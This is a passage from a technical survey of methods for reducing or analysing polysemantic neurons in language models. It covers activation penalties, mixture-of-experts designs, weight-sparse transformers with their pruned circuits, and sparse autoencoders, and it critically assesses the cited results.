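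The L1 penalty reduced the share of active neurons only from about 85% to 60%, and it weakened activations that the model needed. A network can also lower an L1 penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking all its activations and enlarging the next layer's weights to match. Yang and colleagues likewise found L1 ineffective at reducing the number of nonzero activations in their chess models, and hard to tune.

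The penalty on mixed responses targets the same quantity that the polysemanticity score measures, so a better score is weak evidence that the neurons became easier to understand. At the strongest setting, the model's performance collapsed and the score worsened.

The penalty on correlations reduced them by about 40%, but the neurons became more polysemantic. Neurons can be uncorrelated without being monosemantic. Suppose two features, f₁ and f₂, are uncorrelated and have the same variance. A neuron that computes f₁ + f₂ and another that computes f₁ − f₂ have a covariance equal to the variance of f₁ minus the variance of f₂, which is zero. Both neurons are polysemantic, but the penalty is the same as for two neurons that each compute one of the features.

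The penalty can even favour neurons that mix features when those features are correlated, as mentions of dogs and mentions of bones probably are. If two such features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, neurons that represent them separately also have a correlation of 0.5, which the penalty discourages. The correlation falls to zero if the second neuron computes f₂ − 0.5f₁ instead, but that neuron then depends on both features. This may be why polysemanticity rose instead of staying the same.

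Penalties on the overlap between representations have a similar problem. In *SAFR*, Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) trained one-layer text classifiers to give important words more capacity, using a version of Scherlis and colleagues' measure. Deleting the 30% of words with the most capacity then reduced accuracy by 17 percentage points on one sentiment dataset, compared with 4 points for an ordinary classifier, so capacity had become a better guide to which words mattered. But capacity does not depend on whether directions align with neurons, so the result does not show that the neurons became less polysemantic.

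### Mixture-of-experts models as wide, sparse layers

Mixture-of-experts models offer a cheaper way to add neurons. In each layer, a small network called the router selects a few of the available MLPs, the experts, for each token. If expert j has the activations zⱼ, the output weights Wⱼ and the router weight ωⱼ, the layer's output is

y = Σⱼ Wⱼ(ωⱼzⱼ)

where ωⱼ is zero for every expert that the router did not select. Yang and colleagues point out that this is the same as one wide MLP with most of its activations set to zero. For example, their chess models have eight experts with 2,048 neurons each, or 16,384 neurons in total, but compute only the 4,096 neurons of two experts for each token. The model still needs memory for all of them.

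Yang and colleagues designed MoE-X, a mixture-of-experts model, to be easier to interpret. Each expert uses ReLU, which leaves far fewer neurons active than GELU, and the router favors the experts expected to have the fewest active neurons. Because counting active neurons directly would require running every expert, the router uses the mean and variance of each expert's weights to estimate the chance that a neuron's input is positive. The absolute correlation between these estimates and the actual sparsity was above 0.95.

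Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, gave each layer 262,144 experts. Storing that many separately would take too much memory, so they built each expert from two parts. In one version, the layer stores 512 input halves and 512 output halves, and each pairing of an input half with an output half is an expert. In the other, they split each expert into left and right halves.

Yang and colleagues compared these designs in chess models with the same number of active parameters. Switch is a standard mixture-of-experts design, and PEER has very many experts with one neuron each.

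| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction | Validation loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 | 0.211 |
| Switch | 0.424 | 0.734 | 0.212 |
| Dense, with GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 | 0.213 |
| Monet, input and output halves | 0.312 | 0.528 | 0.210 |
| Monet, left and right halves | 0.283 | 0.482 | 0.212 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 | 0.214 |

The standard Switch design scored well above the dense model. MoE-X improved on it mainly in reconstruction (how well the board can be recovered from the activations), and most of that improvement came from ReLU. Adding the sparsity-based router to ReLU experts raised coverage from 0.418 to 0.428 and reconstruction from 0.829 to 0.840. These differences are small enough that they might not appear in repeated runs.

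MoE-X also did well on ordinary text. Its small version had a perplexity of 19.4 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, against 22.8 for a small GPT-2. However, MoE-X had the advantage of using more parameters per token, 180 million to GPT-2's 124 million. Yang and colleagues also had a language model write explanations of 1,000 random neurons and then predict from them which texts activated each neuron. The predictions were about as accurate for the small MoE-X as for the latents of an SAE on GPT-2, and more accurate for the medium MoE-X.

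### Whether Monet's experts are monosemantic

Monet did worse than the dense model on both chess measures of interpretability, although Park and colleagues designed its experts to be monosemantic. Yang and colleagues suspect the cause is that experts share halves. If the router selects two input halves and two output halves, all four combinations become active, so the router cannot choose each expert independently. However, the chess measures evaluate hidden activations, while Park and colleagues claim monosemanticity for whole experts.

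The Monet paper's best evidence comes from removing experts. In a Monet model trained on code, deleting the experts that the router used mainly for Python reduced the share of Python problems the model could solve within 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points, while the average for five other programming languages fell by 1.1. Removing the experts for each of the other languages reduced performance in that language by 9 to 27 points and in the others by less than 2 on average. In a general model, removing 4.1% of the experts, chosen because their use correlated with toxic text, lowered the probability of a toxic continuation of toxic prompts from 0.93 to 0.77 without reducing average benchmark performance.

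These experiments show that groups of experts handle fairly separate domains. That is useful for editing a model, but a Python expert could still respond to several unrelated things in Python code. The evidence for single experts consists mostly of examples, and not all of them clearly show a single meaning. Park and colleagues present one expert as specialized in the geographical sense of "Bay", as in "Bay Area", but four of the five strongest examples they give are the word "Water" in the names of water authorities and utilities. The expert may represent something broader, such as regional institutions, or it may be polysemantic.

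Monet performed slightly worse than a dense model. Its better version, with 4.1 billion parameters, averaged 0.511 on eight benchmarks without examples in the prompt, while the dense model, with 3.8 billion parameters, averaged 0.520. With five examples in the prompt, the scores were 0.550 and 0.567.

### Do ordinary mixture-of-experts models have cleaner neurons?

Many developers already use mixture-of-experts models because they need less computation per token. If the design also reduces polysemanticity, developers get that benefit without any special training for interpretability.

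Mixture-of-experts models could plausibly reduce polysemanticity, because features stored in different experts cannot interfere with each other when the router selects only one expert. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this in a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model with 100 features. They split 20 hidden dimensions between 4, 10 or 20 experts and kept the total number of parameters the same. The dense model stored the most features per dimension, and superposition decreased as the number of experts rose. The dense model also had a lower loss, by about 0.03 to 0.08, although models with many experts came close to it. Chaudhari and colleagues call the result greater monosemanticity, but they measured only superposition. The compressed layer in their experts has no activation function and therefore no neurons.

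Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested how well a probe could detect a concept from between 1 and 64 neurons in 12 real language models. The 58 concepts they chose included parts of speech and elements of code and LaTeX. If a single neuron works nearly as well as 64, the concept probably has a neuron of its own. In mixture-of-experts models, one neuron often did work nearly as well, while probes on dense models usually needed more. The difference between the two kinds of model was largest when the probe used a single neuron.

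The total number of parameters does not seem to explain the difference. OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token, had cleaner neurons than the dense 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Sparser routing was also associated with better results. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, scored lower than a Qwen3 model that uses about 6%. These models differ in other ways too, so the trend is only suggestive.

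The method gives mixture-of-experts models two advantages. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router sent to it, which excluded many texts that might have activated the same neuron. They also reported the best result from any expert in any layer. A model with 100 experts in each of 30 layers has 3,000 places to look for a good neuron, while a dense model of the same depth has 30. A fairer comparison would give both models the same tokens and the same number of candidate neurons.

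Even a perfect probe score would not prove that a neuron is monosemantic. The probe tests whether a concept has a neuron that detects it, but that neuron could also respond to something outside the 58 concepts. Herbst and colleagues suggest interpreting whole experts instead of individual neurons. They used a language model to label hundreds of experts and found that many perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Labeling experts takes less work than interpreting every neuron, but it reveals little about how the neurons in an expert carry out its task.

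## Training with most weights set to zero

Developers can limit each neuron's connections by training a network with most weights set to zero. Limiting only how many neurons are active still lets each neuron connect to every part of the network. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, OpenAI, November 2025) describes small transformers trained with as few as one in 1,000 weights nonzero. The parts of these models that performed simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than the equivalent parts of dense models. However, a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability.

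### Why few connections discourage spreading

Neurons read from and write to the residual stream, and each coordinate of the stream is called a channel. In a dense model the channels are not a privileged basis, since rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match leaves the outputs unchanged. But this adjustment would turn most zero weights into nonzero ones, so limiting the number of nonzero weights gives the residual stream a privileged basis too.

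Suppose one neuron writes a feature to the residual stream and three later neurons read it. Storing the feature in a single channel takes one writing weight and three reading weights, while spreading it over ten channels takes 10 and 30. With a fixed budget of nonzero weights, the 36 extra connections must be removed from elsewhere in the model. An L1 penalty also favours the single channel, but less strongly. Spreading one weight equally over ten channels multiplies the L0 norm, which counts nonzero weights, by 10, but multiplies the L1 norm by only about 3.2.

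The limit on nonzero weights does not directly penalize a neuron for serving two features, but sharing a neuron saves no weights. A neuron with two inputs and two outputs uses four weights, the same total as two neurons with one input and one output each. The shared neuron also writes to both output channels whenever either feature is present, and correcting that error takes more neurons and more weights. Sharing is also less necessary, because a layer can be widened without adding nonzero weights.

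Setting most weights to zero also makes the connections easier to interpret. In a dense model with superposition, many weights link unrelated features only because the features' directions overlap. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post about the OpenAI work, argues that weight sparsity is a straightforward way to rule out these interference weights, provided one treats the neurons and channels themselves as the features.

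### The training procedure

The models follow the design of GPT-2, and most have eight layers and 2,048 channels. Gao and colleagues trained them to predict the next token in Python code that larger language models had written. At each training step, the AdamW optimizer updates all the weights as usual. The procedure then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if it keeps two weights in a matrix containing 0.9, −0.4, 0.05 and −0.02, the matrix becomes 0.9, −0.4, 0 and 0.

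A weight set to zero still receives a gradient, so it can become nonzero again if a single update makes it large enough to be among those kept. Training therefore determines which connections remain, whereas Jermyn and colleagues tried removing connections at random.

Training starts with a dense model and steadily reduces the number of nonzero weights, L0, over the first half of the run. The learning rate rises in proportion to 1/√L0 as the model becomes sparser. The procedure is also designed to leave each neuron with at least four nonzero weights, since a neuron with too few may stop activating.

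Gao and colleagues also limit the activations, but only mildly. At each point where the model reads, writes or computes a value, it keeps the largest quarter of the activations. This helped interpretability, but much stricter limits gave a worse trade-off between interpretability and performance. The MLP neurons use GELU, so the improvement over ordinary transformers does not come from a new activation function.

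Two other design choices protect the sparse structure. The models use RMSNorm, which, unlike LayerNorm, does not subtract the mean of the activations, so a zero remains zero. They also have one dense component, a table that adjusts the prediction using only the most recent token, so the sparse weights do not need to store which tokens commonly follow each other.

### How Gao and colleagues measured interpretability

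They wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. In one task, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, and continue with ".add" or "+=" accordingly.

A pruning algorithm searches for the smallest circuit that can still perform each task. The circuit's nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and places where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel, and its edges are the nonzero weights between them. The algorithm learns an on-off switch for every node by minimising a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes left on. It freezes each deleted node at its average activation over the training data, so the node no longer carries information about the particular prompt.

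The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%. Guessing evenly between the two answers gives a loss of 0.69. Gao and colleagues then averaged the number of edges over the tasks. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with about the same pretraining loss.

Counting edges favors the sparse model because the algorithm deletes nodes, not individual weights. If a dense circuit keeps ten channels and ten neurons that read from them, all 100 edges between them count, even if only a few matter. The sparse model may have only a few nonzero weights in the same place. The factor of 16 therefore partly reflects how the models were built, and does not mean the dense model needs 16 times as many neurons.

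Each circuit is sufficient for its task by construction, since it reaches the target loss with everything else frozen. Gao and colleagues also tested whether each circuit was necessary by freezing only its nodes. Performance dropped severely, so the rest of the network could not do the task equally well without them.

### How one circuit closes a string

The circuit for matching quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Given code such as `print("hello`, the model must predict a double or single quotation mark followed by a closing bracket. The model's vocabulary has separate tokens for `("` and `('`.

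1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark. It produces a positive signal for both kinds.
2. Another neuron in the same layer identifies the kind. Its signal is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head in layer 10 carries this information to the end of the text. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, then takes an average of the tokens' values that gives more weight to better matches. Here the detector supplies the key and the classifier supplies the value. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends mainly to the opening mark.
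4. The head writes the result to the residual stream. A positive result makes the double closing mark more likely, and a negative one makes the single mark more likely.

For example, suppose that in the attention step the product of query and key is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at each of 20 other tokens. The opening mark then receives e⁶/(e⁶ + 20), or about 95%, of the attention. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single mark, and the other tokens have values of zero, the head's output is about +0.95 for a double mark and −0.95 for a single mark.

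This circuit explains how the model does the task, but probably not everything the model does with strings. A constant query gives equal weight to every opening mark, so an earlier string with the other kind of mark would cancel some of the signal. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have 41 connections, and the circuit uses nine of them. Some of the other 32 may handle strings that have already ended.

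Gao and colleagues also checked the nodes on the full range of training data, where some were exactly monosemantic and others were not. One of the cleanest, which the head writes to, is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. They chose this example because it was unusually clear.

### Circuits for harder tasks

In another task, the model has to close a nested Python list with two brackets and a flat list with one. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and the model uses this average as its measure of nesting depth. A later head compares the average with a threshold to produce a yes-or-no decision.

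For a fixed number of opening brackets, the average per token falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among ten. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also make the sparse model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. These predictions are stronger evidence for the explanation than a small circuit alone, because the full model also made the long-list errors.

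The description of this circuit is less complete. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues also left out 59 attention channels and neurons with another 1,217 connections. They doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. They studied only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

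For more complex tasks, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also do other things, although much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful even when weights are sparse. Or their models may have been too narrow, since they had thousands of units per layer, while a large SAE has millions of latents.

### Does pruning find the model's own computation?

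A circuit can be small and perform its task without showing how the full model performs it. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) tested this in two-layer models trained on SimpleStories, a set of simple English stories. The main result partly held up. On two of three tasks, circuits in the sparse models had fewer nodes than those in the dense model. On the third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits. Because Drori counted nodes, the advantage of sparse models does not come only from counting edges.

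Drori then set a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a male character and "when" after one about a female character. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95% probability. The sensible version, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. The nonsense task reassuringly needed more, but the model had no reason to have learned a circuit for it at all. The pruning algorithm can apparently assemble a new computation from existing parts by choosing which nodes to delete.

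A node can also behave differently in a circuit than in the full model. In one circuit, a node indicated whether the first person named in a sentence was male or female, but in the full model its activation at the end of the sentence did not depend on that person's gender.

A third task shows how this can mislead a researcher. The prompts were sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. During pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times on one model, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these circuits had learned the shortcut and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model chose correctly in 81% of those cases, so it could not have been relying on the shortcut.

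Normalisation is one reason a pruned circuit can reach the right answer differently from the full model. Deleting nodes makes the final activations smaller, so the last normalisation step scales them up more than it would in the full model. A few nodes that push towards the right answer can then have a much larger effect than they normally would. When Drori kept the scaling fixed at its original values, the circuits became much larger, but this did not consistently fix their behaviour on new prompts.

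Drori set deleted nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages, and this difference may matter. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later acknowledged that averages might have given more faithful ones, though these would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. Gao and colleagues' necessity test offers some protection against unfaithful circuits, but a node can be necessary in the full model and still play a different role in the pruned one. Gao and colleagues accept that their circuits do not meet the strictest standard, which requires that any supposedly irrelevant activation can be replaced with its value from another text without harming performance on the task.

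Drori's results are evidence against the pruning algorithm but provide little evidence about weight-sparse training itself. It is still unknown whether sparse models would keep their advantage if the algorithm had to find faithful circuits.

### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) tested individual weights without pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, they asked whether a short description could predict when a weight matters. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and showed these to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'", as short Python functions.

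To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applied. Let L₀ be the original loss, L₋ the loss without the weight, and L_f the loss when the weight works only where rule f applies. The share of the weight's effect that the rule recovers is

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀)/(L₋ − L₀)

They then restored the weight only where the rule did not apply and calculated the same share, which they call the inverse. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse. Suppose the loss is 2.000 with the weight and 2.010 without it. If restoring the weight where the rule applies gives 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else gives 2.009, the inverse is 0.1, and the score is 0.9.

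A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. Without the limit on coverage, a rule that always applied would get a perfect score but be uninformative. A random rule that applies to half the text scores only about 0.5.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also tested each rule on text the language model had not seen. The strictest measure, the robust rate, uses ten separate pieces of new text. It counts a weight only if its average score is high enough and reliably better than that of a weight with no clear role.

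| Model | Training data | Pass on the original text | Pass on one new text | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | SimpleStories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | SimpleStories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | The Pile (varied text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The rates cover only nonzero weights in MLP layers. The abstract gives 12 to 31% as the share of weights in the sparse models with a suitable description, but this range matches none of the columns, and the paper does not explain where it comes from. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract of the same work, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which match the rates on one new text. The robust rates are lower but more trustworthy, because a weight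 cannot pass just by being lucky on a single text.

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative, because they share their training data. The robust rate is about six times as high in the sparse model. The comparison between the Python model and Pythia-70m is much less informative. Some of the difference may come from the data, since code contains many fixed keywords and symbols that a short Python rule can easily pick out. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also had to test the Python model on a similar public dataset, because its original training data were not available.

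Even Drori's dense and sparse models are not perfectly matched. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe them as having the same architecture, but Drori's post lists 128 channels for the dense model and at least 1,024 for the sparse ones. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also describe the sparse model as a sparse core with a dense output head (the final matrix that turns activations into predictions), but the post mentions no such head. In the sparse model with 1,024 channels, a dense head would need 1,024 nonzero weights for every token in the vocabulary. The whole model has only about 0.5 million, enough for fewer than 500 tokens. The description may refer to another version of the model, so these results are not good evidence about dense output heads.

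Some of the gap between sparse and dense models may also come from how much each weight affects the loss. Removing one of a dense model's many weights often changes the loss so little that noise dominates the score. About a quarter of the weights with large effects passed the robust test in the sparse models, while the dense models had hardly any such weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that sparse models still did better among weights with effects of similar size.

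About 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model failed the robust test, but some may have failed only because the rules were too limited. One weight in the quote-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the rules could refer only to the current token, and 0.83 when they could also refer to tokens up to eight positions back. Rules of this kind cannot easily express meanings, such as whether a phrase refers to a person.

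The test can also reveal structure that isn't visible in a neuron's activations. One neuron in Drori's sparse model responded to verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced", and its strongest activations would probably have suggested that it had a single meaning. Some of its input weights responded to these verbs, but others lowered its activation for verbs of thought, such as "believed", or responded to commas and full stops. A neuron with one apparent meaning can therefore depend on several kinds of evidence, and a sparse model has few enough connections to examine many of them individually.

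### Why larger models are difficult

In principle, a model with one nonzero weight in 1,000 could skip nearly all of its multiplications. This is hard to exploit on current hardware because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and the nonzero weights are scattered irregularly through each matrix. Gao and colleagues cite about 989 trillion operations per second for the block-multiplying units of Nvidia's H100 chip, compared with about 60 trillion for the units that can handle scattered weights efficiently. Savings during training are further limited because the optimizer keeps gradients and running averages for all the weights, including those at zero.

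Better software could reduce the computing resources needed, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised chips could not make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones. They conclude that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability.

Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than the 124 million parameters of the smallest GPT-2. Widening the models without adding nonzero weights improved performance and made the circuits smaller. Training for longer lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger. A more capable model may therefore need to be wider to stay as interpretable.

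They propose building interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, in the hope that the same kinds of circuits appear in larger dense models. They also suggest linking a sparse model to a dense one to cover only a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception.

Later researchers have used weight-sparse training for comparison while looking for alternatives that take less compute. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the weights of an already trained dense model, and uses a weight-sparse model trained from scratch as a baseline in its experiments on GPT-2 Small. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trains a five-layer model on children's stories, keeping the weights dense but letting only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer be active at a time.

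## Decomposing a trained network with sparse autoencoders

Weight-sparse training produces a new, weaker model, so it cannot directly explain the dense models that people already use. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works on an ordinary model after training and leaves it unchanged. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, in the hope that each direction corresponds to one feature. The resulting latents are usually more selective than neurons. However, they miss part of what the model represents, and the SAE's training objective can favour latents that mix several features.

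### How an SAE works

Training an SAE takes four steps.

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the activation vector x at one place in the network, such as the residual stream after a particular layer.
2. Encode each vector as z = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e). Each entry of z is one latent. The matching row of W_e is the direction that activates the latent, and its entry in b_e sets how strong the match must be. There are often 16 to 64 times as many latents as entries in x.
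3. Reconstruct the vector as x′ = W_d z + b. Each column of W_d is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction.
4. Adjust W_e, W_d, b_e and b to minimise |x − x′|² + λ|z|₁, the squared error plus an L1 penalty on the latents.

Without the sparsity penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct every vector exactly with two latents per coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative values, and reveal nothing new.

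Even with a penalty, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the latents match the features. In the earlier example of two features in one dimension, an SAE with two latents could behave like the ReLU decoder. When both features are active and cancel out, it would reconstruct the resulting 0 perfectly but miss both features.

### How the L1 penalty shrinks features

The L1 penalty makes most latents zero, but it also makes the active ones too small. Suppose x consists of one feature of size a, along a direction of length 1 that the SAE has learned exactly. If the latent has the value z, the loss is

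(a − z)² + λz

The derivative, −2(a − z) + λ, is zero at z = a − λ/2. So the SAE underestimates the feature by λ/2, and drops it if a is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature of size 1 gets a latent value of 0.8, and a feature of size 0.3 gets only 0.1. The encoder can produce these values with a bias of −0.2. This calculation assumes that the columns of W_d have length 1, as they usually do. Otherwise, halving z and doubling the columns would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

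Newer designs limit how many latents are active without penalising their size. TopK SAEs drop the L1 penalty and keep only the k largest latents on each input. JumpReLU SAEs give each latent a learned threshold, and values above it pass through unchanged. Training penalises the number of active latents, L0. Because L0 changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate one.

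| Encoder | Output for (1.0, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1) | Output for (1.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a bias of −0.3 | (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0, 0, 0) |
| TopK with k = 2 | (1.0, 0.6, 0, 0) | (1.0, 0.2, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 | (1.0, 0.6, 0, 0) | (1.0, 0, 0, 0) |

On the second input, TopK activates two latents where one might be enough. The BatchTopK variant limits the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs, so simple inputs can use fewer latents than complex ones.

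Correcting the shrinkage doesn't necessarily make latents easier to understand. The Gated SAE, an earlier design described by Shi and colleagues, applies the L1 penalty only to the decision to activate. At many places in the models tested, it needed about half as many active latents for the same accuracy. But most of the gain came from better directions, and human raters who didn't know which SAE a latent came from rated the two kinds about equally interpretable.

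### From a one-layer model to Claude and GPT-4

*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, made SAEs popular. It decomposed the 512 MLP neurons of a very small, one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 latents. Many latents responded to something recognisable, such as DNA sequences or legal language, and human raters found them much easier to interpret than the neurons.

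Within a year, researchers had trained SAEs with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet. These numbers are a poor measure of how many features the models have, because many latents overlap and others are never active. Only about 12 million of the 34 million latents on Claude were in use. A latent that is never active gets no gradient, so without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in a very wide SAE can go dead. The GPT-4 project reduced this to 7%, partly by training dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

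### Are latents less polysemantic than neurons?

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) compares latents with the model's original coordinates on five datasets of labelled text. For each concept in a dataset, such as a part of speech, it lists the 80 units (latents or coordinates) with the highest average activation. The lists for four parts of speech overlapped by about 38% for the original coordinates of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and by about 18% for an SAE with about 16,000 latents.

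They also measured how much a unit's activations differ between concepts. A score of 0 means the unit has the same distribution of activations for every concept, and 1 means the distributions don't overlap.

| Dataset | Original coordinates | SAE, 16,000 latents | SAE, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
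| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| DBpedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |

Fereidouni and colleagues report that SAEs also reduced polysemanticity in DeepSeek-R1, the other model they tested.

The comparison may overstate the SAEs' advantage. Fereidouni and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the coordinates of a layer's hidden state, which normally means the residual stream. Those coordinates have no activation function, so there is little reason for features to align with them, and MLP neurons would be a stronger baseline.

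The separability score is also an imperfect measure of monosemanticity. A unit that responds to four concepts at four clearly different strengths scores 1, although it is polysemantic. A latent that is always on for one of the four concepts and off for the others scores only about 0.64 by the formula alone. A special rule raises this to 1, but only if the latent never responds to any other concept. The rule also favours SAEs because a rarely active latent may, by chance, respond to only one concept in a small dataset.

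Experiments on removing concepts have given mixed results. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to make the model worse at recognising one concept without affecting the others. Their own method, which weakens an activation in proportion to how likely it is to come from the target concept, was more precise with SAE latents than with the original coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons. Setting the relevant units to zero was more precise with SAE latents in only 19 of 40. If the latents were fully monosemantic, setting them to zero should have worked well too.

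*SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAEs to examine predictions about clinical trials, tested whether units also respond to passages describing a different feature. On these passages, the original coordinates and random directions still scored 36–66%, while SAE latents scored 2–4%. Much of this difference comes from sparsity, since about half of all random directions are active on any given token.

Shi and colleagues report that the best SAEs trained on chess models detected board properties with a coverage of 0.48. SAEs trained on a chess model with random weights reached only 0.11, so the latents reflected what the model had learned. But linear probes reached 0.98 on the same activations, so the SAEs failed to isolate much of the information in them.

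Latents can also make circuits smaller. In tests of subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small open language model, about 100 latents explained most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. The latent circuits also included the SAE's reconstruction errors, which nobody had interpreted.

### What the latents leave out

The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct is often called its dark matter. Anthropic's SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues cite a formula by Engels and colleagues for the unexplained share with N latents:

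0.186 + 2.708 N^(−0.317)

According to this formula, increasing the number of latents from 16,384 to about a million would reduce the unexplained share from 31% to 22%, and no number of latents would bring it below 18.6%. However, this lower limit is extrapolated beyond the SAEs that Engels and colleagues measured.

SAEs miss some features for several reasons. A rare feature contributes little to the average error, so giving it a latent would reduce the loss only slightly. A latent for a feature that is active on most inputs would add to the sparsity penalty on most inputs, so leaving it out can reduce the loss. Other features don't lie along a single direction. For example, the days of the week form a circle in some models, and an SAE may need many latents that each cover part of the circle.

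The reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is partly systematic. A linear function of the activation can predict the size of the squared error with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95, and the passages that large SAEs reconstruct poorly are mostly the same ones that small SAEs do. The error also affects behaviour, since removing the residual-stream errors from the Pythia circuits severely disrupted the model.

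A direction's variance does not reliably indicate how much it affects the model's behaviour. In one case, an SAE used 593 latents to describe a cluster around a direction with very high variance, although changing that direction after the first token hardly affected the model's output. An SAE trained mainly to preserve the model's output used only two latents there. At the same sparsity, replacing activations with reconstructions from this end-to-end training also increased the model's loss by less than 45% as much as with the original training. But SAEs trained on the output alone learned different latents from one random seed to another.

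### Splitting and absorption

Wider SAEs often split one latent into several narrower ones. For example, a latent for apostrophes may become several, each for apostrophes in a different context. Splitting could reveal finer distinctions that the model makes, but the training objective can reward it even when there are none. Makelov and colleagues showed this with artificial data containing two clusters in 100 dimensions. A random set of 1,000 latents achieved a lower loss than the best possible set of two, because every data point had a latent close enough to reconstruct it with low loss.

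Absorption makes a latent that otherwise seems accurate fail to activate on some inputs that have its feature. Suppose a model has a feature for words that start with S, with direction w₁, and another for the word "short", with direction w₂ at right angles to w₁. The activation for "short" is w₁ + w₂, because "short" also starts with S. An SAE with one latent for each feature must activate both, for an L1 penalty of 2. If the "short" latent instead has the direction w₁ + w₂, the S latent can stay off for this word. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the penalty falls to 1, or to 1.41 if the direction must have length 1. Because w₁ and w₂ are at right angles, absorption can happen without superposition in the model.

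Shi and colleagues describe such a case, which Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B. A latent for words starting with S was fairly accurate overall but stayed off for "short". Setting the latent for "short" to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, while no other latent had much effect. The average absorption rate across SAEs reached about 35%, and it rose with width and sparsity. Looking at the S latent's strongest activations would not reveal the problem, because every example would start with S.

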